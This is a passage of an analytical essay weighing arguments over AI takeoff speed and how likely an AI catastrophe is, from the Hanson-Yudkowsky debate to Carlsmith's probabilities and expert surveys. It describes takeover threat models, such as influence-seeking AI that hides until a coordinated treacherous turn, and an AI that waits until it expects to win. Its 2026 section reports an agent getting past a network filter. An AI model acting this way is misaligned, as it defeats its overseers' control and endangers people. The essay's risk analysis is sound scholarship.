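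Speed also affects which project succeeds first. Yudkowsky's second lemma is that careless projects have less work to do than careful ones. He thought that leaving things to chance would give careless projects an advantage "greater than casual altruism is likely to overcome", and that a careful project might gain more from attracting the best researchers than from owning giant supercomputers. He worried mainly that nobody knew how to build a self-modifying machine with known and stable goals, not that malicious people would win the race.

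Suppose the careless project takes a year to build its machine and the careful project takes eighteen months, which gives the careless one the six-month lead in the table. If capability doubles every month, the careless project's machine is 64 times as capable when the careful project finishes, so the extra care may come too late to matter. If capability doubles every two years, it is 19 per cent more capable, and customers, courts and governments can still compare the two products and reject the careless one.

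They might not reject it, because a firm that saves money on safety can also win customers in a slow market. But slow growth makes coming second much less of a disadvantage and reduces the incentive to race, though people's beliefs about growth also matter. Another commenter on Adamczewski's summary observed that arms races depend on people expecting sudden growth to reward whoever moves first. A government that expected this might cut corners even if growth turned out to be slow.

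### The Hanson and Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued online about whether growth would be local to one project or shared across an economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" means a very rapid rise in a machine's abilities. Both men expected machine intelligence to make growth much faster. Hanson thought the gains would spread through trade and imitation, while Yudkowsky thought one AI could improve so quickly that it left everyone else behind.

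Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to let it enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Tools have often improved one another, he wrote, but the gains usually run out soon, and no more than three such episodes in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

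Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. But it had not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, by the time it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have changed much. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

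Yudkowsky saw two real takeovers in history, the origin of life and the rise of the human brain, and asked how Engelbart's team differed from them. His answer was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. Engelbart's tools made some tasks easier but didn't change the brains of the people using them, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be improving the designer itself. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and he saw no reason to think AIs would build on earlier gains better than teams of people with tools.

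Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their dispute suggests. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. It tends to be smaller if competitors can see each other's work, share technical standards or need each other's products. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, but that farming and industry produced much less unequal results, mainly because information had begun to leak. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own. One was that an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

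The development of trained networks has mostly supported Hanson on this question. Rival laboratories use similar methods and buy similar chips, and their researchers publish papers and change employers, so a good idea seldom stays at one laboratory for long. Hanson's case is weaker on the need for a large community, since only a few companies can pay for the biggest training runs. Engelbart's failure is also weak evidence about a machine that could do the research by itself, because his team never had one.

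### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later defended the idea of gradual growth in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018), which gave slow takeoff a testable definition. According to AI Impacts, the essay counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles within a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins.

Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be very fast. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, and it would have to grow by 19 per cent a year to double in four. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner, because weaker systems would transform it before superintelligence arrived.

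He reasoned that before developers build an incredibly powerful AI, they will probably build a slightly worse one, which would bring almost as much growth and military power. No project could then go suddenly from an ordinary world to total dominance, because its rivals would already have systems nearly as good. He rejected the comparison with human evolution, in which a small change to an ape's brain had enormous effects. He expected the usefulness of AI to rise more steadily because developers try to make every version useful, while chimpanzees were not selected for usefulness.

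In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky called the central step invalid because a forerunner with 95 per cent of the technology may have less than 10 per cent of the effect. An hour before the uranium pile in Chicago became critical, it was almost critical but was producing far less power. No cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas came out a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo added rather little to earlier AI methods but broke the trend of progress in computer Go.

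He also doubted that weak AI would show up in economic statistics, because law and habit delay its use. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, would hardly get it to patients any sooner. He expected the world economy to keep growing about 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence abruptly killed everyone.

These examples show that a small technical advance can have a very large effect, but most of them involve one invention crossing one threshold. An AI that does thousands of jobs crosses thousands of thresholds at different times, so its total effect could grow smoothly even if its ability at each job jumps. Since 2021, developers have sold successive generations of language models, each able to do some work that the last couldn't, much as Christiano expected. But world output is far from doubling in four years, so his test remains unmet, and Yudkowsky's prediction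 about growth hasn't failed either.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on the probability of a fast takeoff than their argument suggests. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano put it at about one in three. A later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, raised this to 40 to 50 per cent. Nearly all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow, and the comment gave the most abrupt kind of jump less than 10 per cent.

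### Catastrophe without a leap

Christiano thought AI could be dangerous even if its growth was gradual. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described two ways people could lose control without any machine surprising its makers and quickly gaining a decisive advantage.

In the first story, machines become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can show which message persuades a voter, but not whether voting that way will help create the society the voter wants. Police departments therefore use AI to reduce reported crime and make people feel safe, and the system eventually does this by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, because that works best. Companies use AI to raise profits and end up manipulating their customers. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. In the end, the economy becomes too complicated for people to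 understand, and fixing the problems depends on machines that pursue some other easily measured target.

People do get richer for much of this scenario, so they may never agree that something has gone wrong. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. This competition keeps people from correcting the problem, as speed does in the early texts.

The second story is about systems that seek influence. Training favours whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would do so by default. They would make themselves useful and avoid attention while human institutions remained strong. Small failures would occur, but if people dealt with them efficiently, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming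 enough to prompt a larger response.

The danger comes when society depends so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might start such a failure. Some systems stop behaving as intended, their failure disrupts others, and the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by cooperating. Christiano thinks this differs from an ordinary disaster because powerful systems with their own aims are still there afterwards, and people probably can't get rid of them. In effect, he described a treacherous turn by many systems at once, though not by that name. It could happen without any single machine having a decisive lead.

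Christiano thought both problems would be worse if progress were fast. A very quick takeoff would leave little time for AI to spread through the economy, so the same failures might happen inside one laboratory. But he worried even about a takeoff that lasted several years. In his version of the argument, speed is one source of danger among others, and P3 and P4, the premises about mismatched goals and the reasons they give an AI to seek power, still matter just as much.

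Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, moved further from the early argument. She contrasted the "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt event ends human control, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions caused by AI build up and weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compared this process to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a significant total.

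Her main scenario is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals attack power grids through household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. For example, a population that no longer trusts any news source will struggle to agree on a response to mass unemployment.

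This scenario does not require superintelligence, and people cause much of the harm by misusing AI, so it avoids most of the objections to P2, P3 and P4. But a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if something prevents recovery, and societies have often recovered from depressions, wars and epidemics. In Christiano's second story, the obstacle to recovery is the influence-seeking systems that outlast the disaster. Without such an obstacle, the events of 2040 might leave survivors who could rebuild.

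Adamczewski wrote that *Superintelligence* combined a focus on alignment, an assumption of discontinuity, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace kept the focus on alignment and dropped the discontinuity, but seemed undecided about whether the resulting harm counted as existential. Other writers warned of misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. None of these dangers depends on a discontinuity, and Adamczewski thought they were rarely existential in scale. He also found that the newer arguments had generally been set out in less detail than the old ones.

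Christiano's stories end in existential catastrophe as the early argument defines it, because people permanently lose control of their future. But the slower versions reach that ending less directly. They need further claims about competition, dependence on machines and the failure of many separate attempts at repair, and each of those claims could be false.

### Garfinkel's objection to the jump

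Garfinkel, who had challenged the step from orthogonality to mismatched goals, also questioned the jump in capability. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he objected to the "brain in a box" picture, in which a single very capable system appears in a world otherwise much like today's. He thought it unclear whether anyone should expect the massive jumps by one system that the classic scenarios often involve.

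He described a more gradual path. Each year AI systems can do a few more human tasks, individual systems handle a wider range of tasks, and they work for longer without supervision. By the time some system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most things, and it shares the world with many other highly capable systems, some superhuman in their own fields.

People in that world would have had time to prepare. Garfinkel admitted that having time doesn't guarantee that people will use it well, since governments have known about climate change for decades and still haven't dealt with it properly. But he thought it much better to watch the climate change slowly than to wake up one day and find it completely different. He also expected small safety failures to come before large ones. If advanced AI ran much of the economy and had a deep flaw, people should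 have noticed that flaw in earlier systems whose mistakes couldn't destroy the world.

The early writers gave arguments for a jump. Bostrom devoted a chapter of his book to the speed of takeoff, and Yudkowsky wrote a long paper on the returns to reinvestment. But in those texts they argue mainly that growth could be very fast after a certain point. In 2008, Hanson had raised the separate question of whether that growth would be concentrated in one system, and Garfinkel's criticism is strongest on this question.

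Defenders of the argument can answer Garfinkel in two ways. Yudkowsky argues that a system's behaviour can change suddenly even if the technology advanced gradually, for example if the system waits to act until it expects to win. Christiano argues that catastrophe doesn't require a sudden jump. Both answers make the argument harder to refute but somewhat less persuasive than it originally was, because neither gives a reason to think that people will fail to correct misalignment during the long period of gradual progress. Garfinkel did not conclude that the danger was negligible, and he supported more work on AI safety. But he complained that writers had developed the more plausible recent arguments only in a few blog posts.

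One commenter on Adamczewski's summary pointed out that many people who worry about a sudden jump think it less likely than not, perhaps even very unlikely, but still worth preparing for. Showing that a jump is improbable doesn't answer their case for preparing, though it does count against the claim that catastrophe is the likely outcome.

### Leads and pauses in 2026

Among publicly released models, the leader's advantage is small. On 7 September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one Intelligence Index, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both at 53. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 that month for a model that anyone can download and run. Index points don't convert into months of lead or into power, but these scores look much more like Hanson's shared growth than like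 one project far ahead of the world.

They also leave out systems that developers keep to themselves. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical papers written by a model it had not released. A laboratory's actual lead could therefore be longer than public rankings suggest. As the table of doubling times shows, a lead of the same length would become more valuable if AI began to do most AI research and growth sped up.

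Recent pauses at two AI companies also provide some evidence about correction. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for successful actions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

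On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

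These decisions show that Good and Vinge were at least partly wrong to expect competition to make restraint impossible. Two leading companies saw faults in systems too weak to cause a global disaster and accepted delays to work on those faults. OpenAI also declined to release a model that it might have called aligned enough. This is roughly what Garfinkel predicted for a gradual takeoff. But the September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI resumed its largest run, so the August measures had not solved the underlying problem. Nobody yet knows whether the later measures will.

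The pauses also set developers back less than the same pauses would in a faster takeoff. If one of two equally capable developers stops for two weeks, the other gains an advantage of about 1 per cent if capability doubles every two years, about 8 per cent if it doubles every four months, and nearly 40 per cent if it doubles every month. Faster growth therefore makes developers less willing to pause when a pause would be most useful.

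Anthropic's policy reflects this pressure. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. P6 is easier to defend when the race is close, because each project is more reluctant to stop. But a close race also prevents any one project from dominating the others, which makes P5 harder to defend.

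Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the problem in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI reported that he proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment. Outside evaluators might find a fault earlier, but neither promise requires a company to slow down. Coordination would make pausing less of a disadvantage because no rival would gain from it, but the other large developers would have to join. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

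## How probable the conclusion is

In 2010 a LessWrong user took up Goertzel's complaint that the Singularity Institute had shown only that catastrophe was possible, not that it was likely. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, the user asked the institute to state its probabilities, explain how it had reached them and compare AI with other dangers.

One commenter answered that nobody had the data, and that even if people broke the question into pieces, their estimates for each piece would still be guesses. The poster replied that a formula would be enough, because readers could put in their own guesses. Goertzel joined the discussion and predicted that a formal version would give such a wide range of answers that it would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency.

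### Likely, or likely enough to act on

The early texts contain two easily confused conclusions: that catastrophe is likely, and that it is likely enough, given the stakes, to justify precautions. In 2010 and 2015 the institute's writers argued mainly for precautions, but Yudkowsky and Soares now claim that catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques.

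The first conclusion needs much stronger premises. Suppose each of P1 to P6 has the same probability, given that the ones before it are true. Each must then be about 89 per cent likely for all six to have an even chance of being true. A 5 per cent chance that all six are true requires only 61 per cent each, and a 1 per cent chance requires 46 per cent. Someone who gives each premise a 50 per cent chance should expect humanity to survive, but might still want precautions, just as few people would board an aircraft that had a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing.

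P6, the premise that researchers won't solve the technical problem in time, also plays a different role in the case for precaution. If researchers were certain to fail whatever anyone did, funding their work would be pointless, and the only useful precaution would be not to build the machine. The case for research needs the weaker claim that researchers may fail but more effort would improve their chances.

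Precautions also have downsides. One commenter in the 2010 discussion reasoned that switching on a machine with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone is morally equivalent to killing 6.5 million people. Another replied that if the machine also had a 0.2 per cent chance of saving all of humanity, then by the same calculation it would be better to switch it on. A third pointed out that this doesn't hold if more work beforehand could improve the odds.

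The third commenter is right that the choice includes waiting, but people would die during the wait whom the machine could have saved. Suppose a year of safety work would halve the 0.1 per cent risk, saving 3.25 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so if the machine could have prevented a tenth of those deaths, more people would die because of the delay than would be saved by it. Goertzel had these deaths in mind when he joked that people who avoided building beneficial AI were killing his grandmother. The result changes if the risk is 10 per cent, or if the calculation includes the future generations who would never live. The case for precaution can therefore hold even if catastrophe is unlikely, but it requires either a substantial probability or a great deal of concern for people not yet born.

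This distinction may explain why Goertzel listed Bostrom among those who rejected the Scary Idea. A commenter recalled that Bostrom gave a nearly 50 per cent chance that people would develop AI by 2100, and about a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if they did. Together those figures give about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is far from "highly likely" but high enough to justify years of work on the problem.

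### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, eventually supplied the kind of formula that the poster wanted. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. He didn't rely on an intelligence explosion or on one system dominating the world, so his argument largely doesn't depend on P2.

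He gave each claim a probability assuming the earlier claims were true. The last column shows what the final result would be if that claim were certain and the other figures stayed the same.

| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Result if this claim were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
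| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

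Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's separate claims gives 5.1 per cent, which he rounded to 5. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent without giving new figures for the separate claims. Treating the first two claims as certain would give 9.9 per cent. Raising both 40 per cent figures to 56 per cent instead would give 10.1 per cent.

Those two figures could rise the most, and both depend on people's ability to prevent or correct mistakes. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that never sought power improperly in any situation. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many faults. He also noted that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and that governments might respond to harm on that scale with recalls, new laws or even a worldwide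 ban. Someone who expects a fast takeoff will think such corrections less likely and so choose higher figures.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every claim, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He also worried that detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discussed AI with were already concerned about it. Reviewers who put their own figures into his argument disagreed even more. Soares's estimate was at least 77 per cent, and Thorstad's was far less than one in ten thousand.

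This is much what Goertzel predicted. The formula can't settle how large the risk is, but it shows where people disagree. Thorstad, for example, mainly disputes the claims about power-seeking and how hard it is to build safe systems, so evidence about how long powerful AI will take to develop would do little to resolve his dispute with Carlsmith.

### Correlated steps and missing routes

Yudkowsky objects to estimates of this kind, which he says commit the "multiple-stage fallacy". A forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance, but he won the nomination.

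Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But people fail to imagine how much those steps would change their minds. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and catastrophe takes four steps. Each step has a 90 per cent chance if alignment is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Beforehand, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying four of these together gives a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. The correct answer is 33 per cent, because once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, and the second step has an 82 per cent chance.

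Carlsmith anticipated the objection and restated the argument with three claims instead of six, but still got about 5 per cent. He also restated it in terms of humanity avoiding each step, in case the gloomy wording had affected his judgement. He admitted that these checks were weak, because he had become used to thinking in six steps. But he pointed out that some events do require many things to happen, and a forecaster who uses very few steps can overlook this.

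The chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. For instance, people might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore called his result a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. The adjusted figure still covers only power-seeking AI, and excludes both people who use obedient AI to seize power and the gradual collapse that Kasirzadeh described.

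A fault tree, which engineers use to study accidents, can represent several routes to the same disaster. It starts from the disaster and works backwards through the events that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen together. If any one event would be enough, each alternative raises the total, so two independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 19 per cent chance of disaster. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied this method to superintelligence in 2016, and Kaj Sotala later catalogued alternative ways AI could become catastrophically powerful.

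Luuk drew on both for a model of sudden catastrophe in which a superintelligent system can either start with the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly. A system that starts with the knowledge avoids the slow experiments that limit progress elsewhere in his model. For example, if a weapons system already existed behind a weak password, the machine would not need to invent anything.

### Barriers that would all have to fail

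Cappelen and colleagues approached the question from the other direction in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), asking how humanity might survive over the next few thousand years. They described four barriers, any one of which would be enough, and gave a reason to doubt each:

- Scientists may never find out how to build extremely powerful AI, but recent progress and heavy investment make this doubtful.
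- Humanity may ban the research, but every country would have to give up the benefits.
- Powerful systems may have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, but they may compete with people for resources and resist human control.
- People may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, but the more powerful the systems are, the more reliable this oversight has to be.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four barriers fail. The table shows some of the combinations of probabilities that were considered. Each figure is the chance that a barrier holds if the ones above it have failed.

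| Barrier | Optimist | Even odds | Hopeful about AI's goals | Hopeful about a ban | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific limits | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| A ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Harmless goals | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of destruction | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

They concluded that the chance of destruction is significant, at least about 5 per cent. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident that scientific limits or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI. To keep the overall risk below 5 per cent, that person must also be more than 75 per cent confident that humanity would survive such AI.

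Both this method and Carlsmith's multiply the chances that things go wrong, so the arithmetic is not really reversed. Failures can be correlated here too, since fierce competition between countries could defeat a ban and also lead developers to neglect oversight. The main difference is that under Carlsmith's method a worried person must defend every step towards disaster, while under this one an optimist must say which barrier will hold. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, described this method as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out.

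Neither starting point is neutral. Carlsmith's figure is too low if it leaves out a route to disaster, while the 6.25 per cent figure is too high if it leaves out a route to survival. The philosopher Leonard Dung raised the second point and suggested a fifth way to survive, in which friendly AI systems restrain hostile ones. If that had an even chance of working, the risk would fall to about 3 per cent.

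In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their figures were upper bounds but doubted that they were much too high. They compared the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who considers illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered the main reasons for staying away. But people know those reasons because they have seen friends miss many parties. Nobody has seen a civilisation encounter superintelligence, so a list of ways to survive it is much more likely to be incomplete.

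The long time span also raises Cappelen and colleagues' estimates. A danger with a constant 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years. If the risk were instead 1 per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, the total would stay below 2 per cent. They doubted that the risk would fall so steadily, because each new capability could bring a dangerous period before safety methods caught up.

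Vredenburgh also raised a difficulty for precautionary rules, which require people to avoid policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. If the danger from AI builds up gradually, no single advance may be risky enough to break such a rule, even though the whole series is. Regulators would therefore have to apply the rule to a programme of development and not just to each new model.

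### Arguments that ruin is very likely

In 2023 Chalmers asked for a standard statement, with premises and a conclusion, of the argument that general AI will ruin humanity. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, answered with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He warned that people who expect ruin usually reached that view through many separate pieces of evidence rather than a neat deduction.

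His argument is about AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do. Unless there is a breakthrough in alignment, he expects three things by default:

1. Systems that understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake will want to kill everyone if they can.
2. Early systems won't value human survival in that way.
3. Developers will make early systems powerful enough to succeed, unless countries and companies find a new way to coordinate.

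He adds that neither breakthrough is likely to come in time, and concludes that early systems of this kind will very likely kill everyone. He thinks this will probably happen within five years of the technology's invention, and plausibly within three months or a year.

When an argument depends on several claims that are each "very likely", its conclusion can be less likely than any one of them. If the three expectations and the claim about breakthroughs each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the conclusion would have a 66 per cent chance. For the conclusion to be 95 per cent likely, each would need to be almost 99 per cent likely.

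The first expectation covers two claims. One is that the least careful developers will build dangerous systems, which is fairly easy to believe if the technology spreads widely. The other, which Bensinger called much stronger, is that even the most careful developers will fail to make a very powerful system safe. Among other evidence, he cited Soares's experience that alignment problems had proved difficult, and MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. That failure is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it is weak evidence that much larger teams working with trained networks will fail too, because MIRI was a small institute that worked mostly on idealised agents.

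Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that current training produces goals nobody can predict, and they tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from its developer and eventually destroys humanity. They want governments to agree on an international halt to developing more powerful AI.

They don't multiply probabilities, because they think an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, we can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. This is a good answer to the complaint that their story is too specific, since they don't claim that events will follow it. But we can make the prediction about ice because we have seen it melt and understand why. We have no such experience of superintelligence, so the comparison can't replace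 evidence that nearly every path ends in disaster.

Several critics took the danger seriously but rejected this level of confidence. In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that the book depends on a sudden leap in capability but barely defends the idea. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar criticism and added that an imperfectly aligned AI would not necessarily try to take over. The blogger Scott Alexander was more sympathetic, but he disliked how heavily the story of Sable relies on a new technique that suddenly makes the AI far more capable.

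The book's claim takes P1 and P6 for granted, so its near certainty has to come from the other premises. These reviewers were therefore right to criticize P2 (the premise of rapid improvement) and the step from slightly wrong goals to catastrophic ones.

A common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Even if this is correct, extinction could still be likely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analysed the complaint in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They found no evidence that such talk had caused the surge of investment in AI, and they noted that more investment could also fund work on present harms. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom they quote, does dispute the probability. She calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" because she rejects P3, the premise about mismatched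 goals, and doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of AI researchers on this question. In late 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues answered at least part of the survey. In one version of the question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to about 16 per cent.

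The wording of the question affected the answers. Another group of respondents estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. The difference suggests that many respondents had no settled probability in mind.

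Forecasters with strong records, known as superforecasters, gave much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among AI experts. The tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. It therefore excluded a world in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines, which the researchers' survey included. These definitions explain part of the gap between the two studies, but not the eightfold gap between the superforecasters and the experts in the tournament, who answered the same question. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026.

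The superforecasters' good forecasting record is some reason to trust them, but they earned it on questions that resolved within months or a few years. The AI experts know more about the technology, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to specialize in it. Neither group has a record of predicting events like this one.

People may disagree partly because many of them don't know the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025); "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. The experts surveyed fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. The survey can't show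 that learning the arguments makes people worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about them.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed strongly exchange arguments over several weeks, to test whether discussion would bring their views closer. Afterwards, the concerned group still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Both groups had studied the other side's case, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain a gap that large.

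The participants also looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds. One of the most useful was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might do severe harm, and whether that harm would amount to an existential catastrophe.
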